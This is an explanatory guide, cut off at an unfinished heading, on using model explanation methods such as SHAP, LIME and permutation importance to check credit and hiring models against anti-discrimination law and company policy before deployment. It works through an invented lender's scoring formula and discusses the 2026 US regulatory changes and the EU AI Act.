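# Using model explanation tools to check ethics and legal compliance before deployment

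## What is checked before deployment, and who does the checking

In a pre-deployment check, a developer examines a model against the law or a company's own policy, or commissions someone else to do so, before using the model on real people. The models checked this way help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment. Anti-discrimination law limits the grounds for such decisions. In the United States, for instance, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, marital status and other traits, which lawyers call protected characteristics. Company policy often adds further limits. Explanation tools are software that identifies which facts about a person drive a model's output, and reviewers use them to check whether law and policy allow those facts to count.

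Consumer lending has the longest record of such checks. For about fifty years, US law has prohibited lenders from discriminating, and lenders have used algorithms for most of that time, as Black, Bogen and colleagues point out in *The Fair Lending Model* (2026).

### The model, and an invented lender

A trained decision model is a program that turns facts about a person, called inputs or features, into a number or category that an organisation then acts on. The developer chooses the inputs and the type of model. A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to fit its outputs as closely as it can to the outcomes of past cases, such as old loans with a record of who repaid. Because nobody writes the resulting rule line by line, the developer may have to examine the finished model to learn what the rule is. The rule may rest on a pattern in the old loans that no lender would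 have written into a rule.

A small example makes the later steps easier to follow. The lender in it is invented, and so are all its figures. It scores each applicant as

score = 10P + 5Z

where P is the applicant's payment record, from 0 to 10, and Z is the number of years at the current address, capped at 10. The lender approves anyone who scores 90 or more. Its applicants fall into two groups, A and B, which differ in some protected characteristic.

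| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average payment record (P) | 7 | 6.5 |
| Average years at address (Z) | 6 | 3 |
| Approved | 600 | 400 |

Group membership is not an input. Two applicants with the same payment record and the same number of years at their address get the same score, whichever group they belong to.

### What counts as an explanation

An explanation of a model describes how its inputs lead to its outputs. A local explanation covers one decision, and a global explanation covers the whole model. For example, an applicant with a payment record of 7 and three years at the same address scores 70 + 15 = 85, five points too few for approval. A local explanation might be that the payment record supplied 70 points and the address 15, or that one more year at the address would have led to approval. A global explanation would be that, for every applicant,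 one point of payment record is worth two years at an address, a payment record of 9 is enough for approval on its own, and nobody with a payment record below 4 can be approved.

The difference matters for a compliance check because an accurate explanation of one case can be misleading about others. Suppose a second applicant has a payment record of 3 and two years at the address, for a score of 40. Even the full ten years would raise the score only to 80. A reviewer who saw only this file could reasonably conclude that length of residence had no effect on the outcome, but a single year decided it for the first applicant. Laws and policies usually cover how a lender treats all its applicants, so a reviewer needs either an explanation of the whole model or enough well-chosen cases to substitute for one.

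The invented score is also an interpretable model, because people can read its formula, which fully describes what it does. Short decision trees and the points-based scorecards of traditional lending are interpretable too, but many models in use are not. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of British financial firms, found that gradient boosting accounted for 32% of all reported uses of AI, far more than any other type of model. Gradient boosting adds together a long series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. A person can read any one of the trees, but would struggle to read hundreds and add up their results mentally. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, came second at 10%.

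For models like these, developers turn to post hoc explanations, which a separate method computes after training, often by changing the inputs and recording how the output changes. SHAP, the best-known family of such methods, gives each input a number for its contribution to an output. A post hoc explanation can be wrong about the model because it is computed separately, usually with approximations. Its fidelity is how accurately it describes the model. Fidelity is not a concern for the formula 10P + 5Z, because the formula is the model. *Explaining the unexplainable*, a trade article in InvestmentNews, gives the common view that interpretable models may lose some predictive power and that heavily regulated businesses often prefer them anyway. How much they lose, if anything, depends on the data.

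A check needs both a measurement of the model's results and an explanation of how the model works, because they provide different evidence. The invented lender approved 60% of group A and 40% of group B, which anyone can work out from the list of decisions and each applicant's group without knowing the formula. This shows the gap, but not whether it comes from payment records, years at an address or both. A reviewer who studied only the formula, 10P + 5Z, would find no mention of group and could not tell that one group fared worse. The same formula would produce no gap if both groups had the same spread of payment records and years at an address.

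An explanation can show that each year at an address counts for five points, but neither kind settles whether the lender may count those years, given that group B moves house more often. Someone has to decide that based on the law and business need.

### Who asks, and what they want to know

Several people have reason to examine the same model, each with different questions. Large financial firms separate the team that builds a model (the "first line") from the team that reviews it for risk and compliance (the "second line"). The table lists each person's question as it applies to the invented lender.

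| Person | Position | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | First line | Does the score predict repayment, and do the two inputs behave as expected? |
| Validator | Second line | Is the design sound, and does the developer's account of it hold up when someone else tests it? |
| Compliance lawyer | Second line | Does the score put anyone at a disadvantage on forbidden grounds, and can the lender justify counting years at an address? |
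| Outside auditor | Hired from outside the firm | Does the evidence support what the lender claims about the score? |
| Regulator | Public authority | Has the lender met its legal duties, and can it prove that it did? |
| Affected person | Applicant | Why did the lender refuse me, and what could I change? |

An answer that satisfies one of these people may be useless to another. The applicant who scored 85 learns something from hearing that one more year at the address would have been enough, but the lawyer learns little from it because she is asking about two thousand applicants. The developer may be satisfied once the inputs push the score in a sensible direction, even though there could still be a large gap between the groups.

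The separation between the lines exists because people are poor judges of their own work. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023), a set of policy case studies, describes this problem using a scheme from Metcalf and colleagues. In that scheme, accountability requires someone who supplies information about a system, a forum that evaluates the information, and consequences that follow from the forum's judgment. When only developers use explanation tools, they compute the explanation, judge whether it is good enough and decide what to do about it. They have a conflict of interest at each stage, and no outsider can force a change.

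In 2011, US bank regulators issued guidance on model risk known as SR 11-7. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", which meant criticism of a model at every stage of its development and use by people independent of its builders, competent to find faults and influential enough to get changes made. The guidance was not binding and prescribed no explanation method. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* presents this looseness as an advantage for explanation tools, because several imperfect explanations can give a validator useful leads even when none is reliable enough to demonstrate compliance with a precise rule. British bank supervisors likewise rely on model risk principles that apply to any technology, according to RegAlert's *The Bank and PRA Response to HMT, DSIT and DBT on AI* (2026).

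The affected person has no role in this process and sees neither the model nor the review. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give refused applicants the specific reasons for the refusal. That duty applies to each applicant separately, after a decision, so a lender could fulfil it for every applicant without anyone having compared the two groups.

### Who has used explanation tools, and for what

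*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020), the first close study of how organisations used explanation tools, found that the users were mostly engineers. It drew on two rounds of interviews with roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations. The software company Fiddler Labs led the first round, which consisted of about twenty hour-long conversations with data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. The interviewers asked about their work, their difficulties and whether explanations would help. The second round covered about thirty people at some twenty organisations, most of which were members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for the field. Interviewers asked which explanations the organisation used, who read them and when. About half of these interviewees were researchers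 or engineers, and about a third were executives.

The data scientists in the first round wanted help with finding out why a model performed badly, noticing when incoming data drifted away from the training data, giving reasons to customers and other departments, and getting through internal review. Those in finance said risk and legal teams had to examine every model before the firm could use it. The data scientists hoped explanations would help show that a model was sound, for example by revealing whether a tiny change in an input produced a suspiciously large change in the output.

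In the second round, attributions to individual inputs were the most common type of explanation, and machine learning engineers were the most common readers. Bhatt and colleagues describe eight uses in detail. Engineers read the explanations in five, and loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators read them in the other three. None of the eight gave the explanation to the person affected by the decision. Interviewees gave several reasons for keeping explanations in-house. The explanations often contradicted what subject experts believed, sometimes because the model had learned a coincidental pattern in the data. Some took too long to compute while a customer waited, and some could leak private information. One research scientist said that senior managers had strongly promoted explainability, though in some firms it had become a formality.

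Much of this engineering use took place before deployment, and Bhatt and colleagues call it auditing, though it was auditing in a limited sense. The engineers checked whether the inputs that mattered most made sense to them or to an expert. This can catch mistakes, but a model can pass the check and still break a rule that nobody had in mind. None of the interviewees reported deploying a global method, so the explanations in use covered one decision at a time. The sample was small and came largely from one organisation's membership, so it is good evidence about motives and obstacles but weak evidence about how common any practice was. The study describes the field as it stood before 2020.

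The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's conduct regulator for finance, provide firmer numbers on use in surveys they run every two or three years. Of the 118 firms in the 2024 survey, 75% used AI. Among those using AI, 81% applied some explanation method and more than half applied three or more. Feature importance, which the Bank of England describes as a general ranking of the inputs, was used by 72%, and methods based on Shapley values, the idea behind SHAP, by 64%. Such a ranking is a crude global explanation, so practice in British finance had moved beyond the purely local explanations of the earlier interviews.

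These percentages count firms, so a firm that explains one of its fifty models counts as much as a firm that explains them all. The median large international bank in the survey had 49 uses of AI. It is also unclear from the figures whether a developer or a compliance lawyer read the results. Another finding from the same survey is reason for some caution about what the tools had achieved. Only 34% of firms using or planning to use AI said they completely understood the AI they used, while 46% said they partially understood it, largely because they had bought systems from other companies.

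That difficulty is prominent in the latest edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October. It drew responses from 196 firms, of which 105 completed the full questionnaire, and 86% used AI, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The regulators warned against close comparison with earlier years because the respondents and the scope of the survey had changed. Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026) reports that outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated most important to their business, up from 35% in 2024. While 77% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the systems they had built themselves, 24% reported it of those they had bought, and 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and on contract terms. 54% said it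 was difficult to apply model risk principles to suppliers' models.

Before deployment, a validator at a firm that buys its model may have no access to the training data or the model's internal structure. The validator can then use only explanation methods that work by sending in cases and recording the answers, and only if the supplier permits it. The problem also affects hiring, since human resources had the highest share of bought-in systems of any business area in the 2024 survey, at 65%.

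## Turning a law or policy into a question about the model

Laws and company policies use ordinary words, but a reviewer needs something more exact to test a model. A lender's ethics policy might include the rule "No decision may rest on where someone lives," yet two careful reviewers could apply it to the same model and reach opposite results. Before testing, they need to break the rule into parts and write down what would count as a breach. If they wait until they see the results, they will be tempted to choose whichever reading the model passes.

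### Breaking a rule into parts

To decide whether the invented lender's score, 10P + 5Z, complies, the reviewer first has to know what the policy means by "where someone lives". If it means location, such as a postcode, the score complies, because Z is how long an applicant has stayed somewhere, not where that is. If the people who wrote the policy wanted to keep housing out of lending altogether, Z breaks the rule. No tool can determine which they meant, so the reviewer has to ask them.

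The phrase "rest on" is harder to interpret. Suppose the policy does cover years at an address. On a wide reading, a decision rests on any input that enters the score, so all 2,000 of the lender's decisions break the rule. On a narrow reading, a decision rests on an input only if a different value of that input would have reversed it. Under this reading, only decisions about applicants with a payment record of at least 4 but below 9 can break the rule, because Z cannot change the outcome for anyone else. A reviewer can check the wide reading from the formula alone, but checking the narrow one requires rerunning each applicant's case with other values of Z and counting the reversals.

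The reviewer also has to define "decision", since lenders set interest rates and credit limits too. The reviewer then identifies what could reveal a breach of each part of the rule: an explanation of how the inputs drive the output, a statistic about outcomes, or a person's judgement about facts outside the model. The table shows these steps for the rules discussed below.

| Rule | Question about the invented score | Evidence that could reveal a breach |
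|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment, open | Would any decision change if only the applicant's group changed? | Explanation: the formula, or pairs of test cases |
| Disparate treatment through a deliberate stand-in | Did the lender choose years at an address in order to keep out group B? | Judgement, from records of how the lender designed the score |
| Disparate impact: disparity | Does the lender approve group B less often? | Outcome statistic: 40% against 60% |
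| Disparate impact: justification | Do years at an address help to predict repayment, and does the lender need them? | Repayment statistics, then judgement about the need |
| Disparate impact: alternative | Would another score predict about as well with a smaller gap? | Statistics from other models; an explanation may suggest which to try |
| Sound design | Does the score behave as a lending expert would expect, and does it predict well? | Explanation, comparison with other models, repayment results |
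| Company policy on addresses | Would a different address, with all else equal, change any decision? | Explanation: rerun cases, once the policy's owners have defined "address" |

### Disparate treatment

A reviewer can test whether a model directly uses a protected characteristic by changing only that characteristic in a set of cases and checking whether the decisions change. The invented score passes this test because group is not an input.

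Deliberate proxies for protected characteristics are much harder to detect. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, revised Regulation B, the main regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a critical commentary by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, quotes the new wording. Under the revised interpretation, a criterion that looks neutral breaks the Act only if it works as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" by protected characteristic.

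Suppose a manager at the invented lender wanted fewer customers from group B, learned that its members move house often, and added years at an address to the score for that reason. At a rival lender, an analyst added the same input because it predicted repayment. Both lenders now use the score 10P + 5Z, so any explanation of one score is equally true of the other, but only the first lender has practised disparate treatment. The evidence of that difference is in emails, minutes and records of why each team chose its inputs. An explanation can still help a reviewer decide where to look. If an input adds little to the prediction of repayment but a great deal to the gap between groups, she has good reason to ask who added it.

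Statistics about outcomes can support such a case without proving it. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) contains the new rule and the agency's answers to public comments. One industry commenter said that some evidence about effects would still matter, for instance where a lender applies a neutral policy inconsistently. Others asked the agency to state that a statistical imbalance is never enough on its own.

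### Disparate impact in three steps

Before the change, the official commentary on Regulation B set out an "effects test" for disparate impact. A lender's practice could be unlawful, even without intent to discriminate, if it disproportionately harmed a protected group. The lender had a defence if the practice met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by less disparate means. Applying the test therefore means checking for a disparity, then for a business justification, then for a less disparate alternative.

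Disparity is measured by comparing outcomes between groups. The hypothetical lender approves 40% of group B and 60% of group A, so its adverse impact ratio, the first rate divided by the second, is 0.67. To calculate this, the lender has to know or estimate each applicant's group, which US law often prevents it from asking about. The reviewer also has to choose which outcomes to compare, because a lender with equal approval rates may still charge one group more.

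For the justification step, the lender can test how well the score predicts repayment on old loans when it includes Z and when it leaves Z out. An explanation of the score cannot provide that evidence. Even if including Z clearly improves prediction, someone still has to judge whether the lender's need is legitimate and whether an improvement of that size serves it.

The alternative step concerns scores the lender may never have built. A reviewer might guess from an explanation of the current score that halving the weight on Z would narrow the gap, but the only way to check is to build the new score and measure both its accuracy and its gap.

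### What US law requires since July 2026

For most consumer loans, federal regulators no longer apply this three-step test. The CFPB published its rule on 22 April 2026, and since 21 July Regulation B has stated that the effects test does not apply under the Act. The agency adopted the proposal unchanged, although most of the roughly 64,500 people and organisations that commented opposed it.

The dispute is over whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself still forbids disparate impact. The Act makes it unlawful to discriminate against an applicant "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. The CFPB says those words concern a lender's reasons. It contrasts them with the employment statute, which covers acts that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker, and the Fair Housing Act, which covers acts that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The Supreme Court relied on such phrases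 when it allowed disparate impact claims under those two laws, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has none.

Opponents reply that the Court did not always require a phrase about effects. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), it also allowed claims based on effects under the Fair Housing Act's section on property loans, which has no such phrase and is worded similarly to the credit statute. The CFPB answers that the same section exempts property appraisers, and that this exemption would be pointless if only intentional discrimination were unlawful. Opponents also cite a statement in a 1976 Senate report that courts were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices. The CFPB replies that a committee report cannot add words that Congress left out of the statute.

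The textual argument is serious, but the property loan ruling makes it less than conclusive, and the case law does little to settle the question. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have accepted disparate impact claims under the credit statute, and two have assumed without deciding that such claims exist. None analysed the text closely, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on the point. Courts also need not defer to the agency's reading, because the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright* (2024) that judges decide for themselves what a statute means.

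Two lawsuits may bring an answer. On 27 May 2026 the National Fair Housing Alliance, the advocacy group Rise Economy and two companies that test models for discrimination, BLDS and SolasAI, sued the CFPB in the federal court in Washington. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, reports that they did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and that written arguments continue until 12 January 2027. It predicts an appeal and that the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB. On 29 October the National Urban League and an association of community developers filed another challenge in Massachusetts, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them. Meanwhile, lenders remain subject to the revised regulation.

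Several other laws still require attention to disparate impact:

- **Housing loans.** The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, home equity loans and loans for home improvement. The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate impact regulation, but repeal would not undo the Supreme Court's 2015 reading of the statute.
- **Employment.** The Court has recognised disparate impact in hiring and promotion since *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and Congress wrote the burdens of proof into law in 1991. A presidential order of April 2025 made it federal policy to stop using the doctrine wherever possible, but an order cannot repeal a statute, and workers can bring their own claims.
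- **State law.** New York and Illinois have credit discrimination statutes that courts or state agencies have read to cover disparate impact. On the day the CFPB published its rule, New York's financial regulator wrote to lenders to remind them of this. Maryland wrote discriminatory effects into its housing law in May 2026.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* therefore advises lenders in several states not to treat the rule as permission to stop monitoring. It adds that private plaintiffs can still argue in court that the federal credit statute covers disparate impact. If the invented lender makes personal loans in New York, its reviewers should still measure the 20-percentage-point gap, even though the CFPB would no longer treat it as a possible breach.

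The change also sharpens the conflict between reducing disparate impact and avoiding disparate treatment. The CFPB wanted the rule partly because it was concerned that lenders afraid of disparate impact claims would take protected characteristics into account when designing their policies. A lender that adjusts its score to help group B therefore needs to consider whether the adjustment could count as disparate treatment.

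### Sound design under the new bank guidance

On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on model risk, with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps the principle of effective challenge by independent experts. It describes validation, which normally takes place before a model's first use, as a combination of checking the design, comparing outputs with real outcomes, and monitoring.

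The design checks assess "conceptual soundness", which covers the choice of data, the assumptions and the construction of the model. A validator can evaluate the underlying theory of some models directly, but for others, according to the guidance, alternatives "such as interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. For example, a validator could use SHAP to see which inputs drive a gradient boosting model, compare the model's results with those of a simple scorecard, or do both.

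SR 26-2 is not an enforceable standard. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act on violations of law and unsafe practices. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and change quickly, so a bank that uses a language model to assess applicants has to design its own controls. The principles apply to models bought from outside suppliers, even when the supplier withholds the code and data.

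A favourable validation is also weaker evidence of legality than it may appear, because SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. The invented score could predict repayment well, behave as its developer described and earn the bank a profit, and still breach New York's law on credit discrimination.

### What the EU AI Act requires of developers

In the European Union, explanation is closer to a legal duty. The AI Act of 2024 classifies certain uses as high-risk, including scoring people's creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and deciding who qualifies for public benefits. It places its main duties on the "provider", meaning whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under their own name. A bank that builds a credit model for its own use is therefore a provider.

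| Provision | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| Article 9 | Identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and test against measures and thresholds set in advance |
| Article 10 | Examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and act on them |
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Write technical documentation before release, covering the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them |
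| Article 12 | Build in automatic logging |
| Article 13 | Make the system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it properly |
| Article 14 | Design it so that people can oversee it, understand its limits and override it |
| Article 15 | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |

These duties were to begin on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology law, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses named above and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety rules. Providers of credit and hiring systems normally assess their own compliance, so an internal check will often be the only one before release.

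Articles 13 and 14 and Annex IV of the Act require some form of explanation. The "users" in Article 13 are organisations that operate the system, such as a bank that buys a credit model, and the instructions they receive must cover any features that help to explain its output. Annex IV requires an account of what the system optimises for and how much its parameters matter. None of these provisions prescribes a method, so a printed scorecard might satisfy them better than a complex model with SHAP values. Articles 9, 10 and 15 concern risks, data and performance, and explanation is only one way to investigate these.

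US discrimination law imposes no general duty to explain a model before using it, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons only after they refuse credit.

### Trying to write an explainability rule

"Transparent enough to interpret" is as ambiguous as the policy on addresses. Nahar, Rowlett and colleagues studied whether people could write a clearer rule and agree on what would show compliance. They presented their paper, *Regulating Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, in 2024 at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

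The experiment lasted ten weeks and paired a sociology undergraduate with a computer science undergraduate. Each had a doctoral student and a professor as advisers. The experiment began with a week of background reading, followed by seven weekly rounds. In each round, the sociology student drafted a policy, and the computer science student tried to comply with it by producing explanations and evidence for a medical or lending model. To expose loopholes, she often also built a deliberately bad model or explanation that met the policy's wording. The whole team then discussed whether the response satisfied both the policy's text and its purpose.

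One early draft called for the system to indicate its "confidence", which could have meant the model's own probability, its accuracy or a figure from the explanation tool. A later draft deferred to "industry best practices", but the engineers knew of no agreed standard. Another limited explanations to three lines of 12-point type, so the student who had to comply could not fit in enough information or include charts. After the team dropped the limit, the explanations became longer and easier to understand.

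Some of the policy writers' aims became clear only when they saw a concrete answer. The first explanation of a heart disease model listed age and sex as the key factors, which complied with the draft rule. The next included a SHAP chart that also showed the contribution of cholesterol, and the policy writers much preferred it because patients can do something about cholesterol. Nobody had written into the rule that explanations should help patients act. Later drafts named the intended readers and what each group needed the explanation for.

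The largest change concerned evidence. At first the team accepted what was easy to document, such as the origin of the data, accuracy for each protected group and SHAP output. In the sixth week they realised that none of this showed whether a reader understood the explanation, and concluded that developers would often need human-subject studies to show this. The final week's draft required plain language at the reading level of a 13- or 14-year-old and one example each of good use and misuse, but it still did not require proof that the explanations worked.

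Nahar and colleagues are optimistic because two students with expert guidance produced usable drafts in two months. However, the same small team wrote the rules, complied with them and judged the results, using public data and no real product. They also did not recommend any one policy. The experiment is better evidence of how a vague rule fails, and of the value of discussing proof while drafting a rule, than of whether a developer with money at stake would comply in good faith.

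### Whether a known rule is a justified one

In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and the computing researcher Solon Barocas argue that a reader may fully understand an explanation and still be unable to judge the model. They call a model inscrutable if its rules are too complex for anyone to follow, and non-intuitive if people can follow the rules but cannot see why the inputs should be related to the outcome. Explanation tools help with inscrutability but may not help with non-intuitiveness.

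Selbst and Barocas argue that people usually want to see a model's rules so that they can judge whether the rules are justified, and that they judge by whether the rules make sense to them. This intuition can lead them to reject a valid rule or accept an unjustified one. A strange rule may be valid, since developers use machine learning partly because it finds patterns that people miss. A familiar rule may get through because a reviewer can easily invent a story for it. For example, a rule that gives five points for each year at an address sounds reasonable if she thinks of settled people as dependable. But she still doesn't know whether the pattern holds in the lender's data, whether the lender tried anything else, or whether predicting repayment was the right aim. For that she needs to know how the developers chose the aim, the data and the inputs. Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers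 to document these choices, so that others can evaluate the process as well as the finished model.

Selbst and Barocas's objection is strongest for disparate impact and sound design, where the reviewer has to weigh a reason that the law may permit. It is weaker where a law or policy forbids a reason outright, because the reviewer doesn't need to ask whether that reason predicts well. For example, if the invented score gave group A ten extra points, the reviewer could reject it from the formula alone.

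There is also a case for using intuition to find faults. In the policy experiment, the computer science student deliberately trained a biased model to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and explained that it weighed age heavily for patients over 50 and hardly at all for younger ones. The policy side sensed that something was wrong, and their questions helped expose the bias. They could recognise bad explanations before they could agree on what a good one would be. This supports using explanations to raise suspicions, though the student had planted this fault and a subtler one might have gone unnoticed.

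Developers write the documentation, so they may leave out an awkward motive or give a tidy reason for a choice they made by accident. A validator can check their account against an explanation of the model. If the invented lender's file describes years at an address as a minor factor that only separates close cases, the formula contradicts it, because ten years at an address are worth 50 points, as much as half the range of the payment record.

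## Choosing an explanation method

Post hoc methods differ in which of a model's inputs they change, what values they substitute and how they summarise the results, and these choices affect the explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys methods that give each input a number and concludes that all of them rely on assumptions. Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report these assumptions with the numbers, and compliance reviewers have the same reason to record them.

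### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on one input. The reviewer takes old cases with known outcomes and measures how well the model predicts them. She then shuffles that input's values among the applicants and measures again. The drop in accuracy is the input's importance. The result of one shuffle depends partly on chance, so she repeats it several times and averages the drops.

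The AUC, or area under the curve, is a common measure of accuracy. For a lender, it is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen borrower who repaid above one who defaulted, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose the invented lender's score, 10P + 5Z, has an AUC of 0.75. If the AUC falls to 0.65 when the reviewer shuffles payment records (P) and to 0.73 when she shuffles years at an address (Z), the score's accuracy depends mainly on payment records.

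The reviewer chooses the cases, the accuracy measure and whether to shuffle related inputs together. Cases from outside the training data are better, because a model may rely on an input that helps it reproduce the training cases but not predict new ones. Shuffling related inputs together matters when two of them carry nearly the same information, such as late payments over the past 12 months and over the past 24. If she shuffles each separately, the model can still use the other, and both can look unimportant. The method takes little computation, since shuffling each of two inputs ten times for 2,000 applicants requires 40,000 scores and no retraining.

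Permutation importance helps a validator judge whether a model relies on sensible inputs. It doesn't show whether a higher value helps or hurts an applicant. It can also miss an input that matters to a compliance lawyer. If a model gives weight to an input unrelated to repayment, that input may reverse many decisions, but shuffling it will barely affect accuracy.

### Partial dependence and individual curves

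A partial dependence curve shows how the average output changes with one input. To draw one for years at an address (Z), the reviewer sets Z to 0 for all 2,000 applicants, keeps their payment records unchanged and averages the scores. She repeats this for every value up to 10. The average payment record is 6.75, so the curve starts at 67.5 and rises by five points a year to 117.5.

An average can hide opposite effects. Suppose another model added five points a year for homeowners and subtracted five for tenants. With equal numbers of each, its average curve would be flat. Individual curves, which plot each applicant separately, would show the difference, with half rising and half falling. For the invented score, the individual curves are all parallel. An applicant with a payment record of 7 goes from 70 to 120, and one with a payment record of 3 goes from 30 to 80.

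These curves suit questions about the direction and shape of an input's effect, such as whether a better payment record ever lowers a score. The reviewer chooses which applicants to include, which values to try and whether to plot scores or approvals. Testing eleven values for each of 2,000 applicants requires calculating 22,000 scores.

The method pairs every value with every applicant, which creates some combinations that no real person has, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years of mortgage payments. The training data contained no such cases, so the model's output for them may be arbitrary. A reviewer can reduce the problem by trying only values that occur among similar applicants.

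### Surrogate models and LIME

A surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complicated one. The reviewer runs a set of applicants through the complicated model, then trains the simple one to reproduce its outputs. For example, a short decision tree that matches 95% of the decisions of a lender's gradient boosting model gives a rough picture of how that model decides. With 2,000 applicants, the tree disagrees with the model on 100, and all 100 could belong to the same demographic group. A short tree also leaves out most inputs, so an input's absence from the tree is weak evidence that the original model ignores it. The reviewer chooses the surrogate's type and size. A larger tree imitates the model better but is harder to read. The method takes little computing, since the reviewer scores each applicant once and trains one small model.

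LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains a model's output for a single applicant. The software creates variations of the applicant's data, often several thousand, and runs each through the model. It then fits a simple formula, called a surrogate, to the results and presents the formula's weights as the explanation. The variations closest to the real applicant have the most influence on the fit.

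The reviewer has to decide how close the variations must be to the original case, and Sarpong and Commey count this choice among the method's built-in assumptions. Different ranges can produce different weights, each correct for the range used. For the invented applicant with a payment record of 3 and two years at the address, suppose LIME works from the lender's decisions, not the scores. If the variations stay within one point of payment record and two years of residence, the highest possible score is 60, so the lender refuses every variation and both inputs get a weight of zero. If the variations cover the full range of both inputs, the lender approves some of them and both weights become positive.

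LIME is useful for a first look at a surprising decision. It creates its variations at random, so a reviewer should run it more than once and check that the weights stay about the same.

### Shapley values and the choice of baseline

SHAP compares the model's output for one applicant with a baseline and divides the difference among the inputs. It uses a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among its members. The software adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the model's expected output, and averages each input's changes over every possible order.

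The formula for input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the values of those inputs are known. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. The second is the change in expected output from adding i to S. The results for all the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and the baseline.

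When a score is a weighted sum of its inputs, each input's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the baseline value. The table shows this calculation for the applicant with a payment record of 7 and three years at the address, whose score is 85.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Payment record | Years at address | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero on both inputs | 0 | +70 | +15 | +85 |
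| Average of all applicants (P = 6.75, Z = 4.5) | 90 | +2.5 | −7.5 | −5 |
| An applicant who just passed (P = 8, Z = 2) | 90 | −10 | +5 | −5 |

All three rows describe the score accurately, but they support different conclusions. This person's short stay at the address lost her points compared with the average applicant, but gained her points compared with the applicant who just passed.

The right baseline depends on the question. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the reasons US lenders give for refusals should be based on a comparison close to the approval line, because the applicant wants to know why the lender refused when it could have approved. The official commentary on Regulation B gives an example of this, comparing the applicant with the average of people at or slightly above the passing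 score. The result still depends on which passing applicants are used, as the third row of the table shows, so *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) averages the results over a set of them. For a review of the whole model, all applicants are a more natural baseline.

For a model with d inputs, the full calculation covers 2^d sets of inputs, which is just over a million for 20 inputs and over a billion for 30. KernelSHAP, a version that works with any model, samples some of the sets and estimates the values by regression. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) points out that this sampling introduces error. TreeSHAP is much faster, but it works only for models made of decision trees and needs access to the trees.

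The reviewer must also decide whether to group related inputs. A credit model may have separate inputs for payments 30, 60 and 90 days late, and an explanation tool may give each a modest value even though late payment as a whole matters a great deal. In tests on credit card models, FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) found that different tools' explanations of complex models agreed much more closely once the researchers grouped such inputs.

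*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* warns that adding up the separate values of inputs usually gives the wrong figure for the group. Suppose a model subtracts six points only when three warning flags are all present, and the baseline has none of them. Each flag gets a value of −2. If the reviewer treats two flags as one input, the pair and the remaining flag split the six points equally, so the pair gets −3, whereas adding the two separate values gives −4. The software therefore has to treat the group as a single input from the start.

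### Two ways to fill in a missing input

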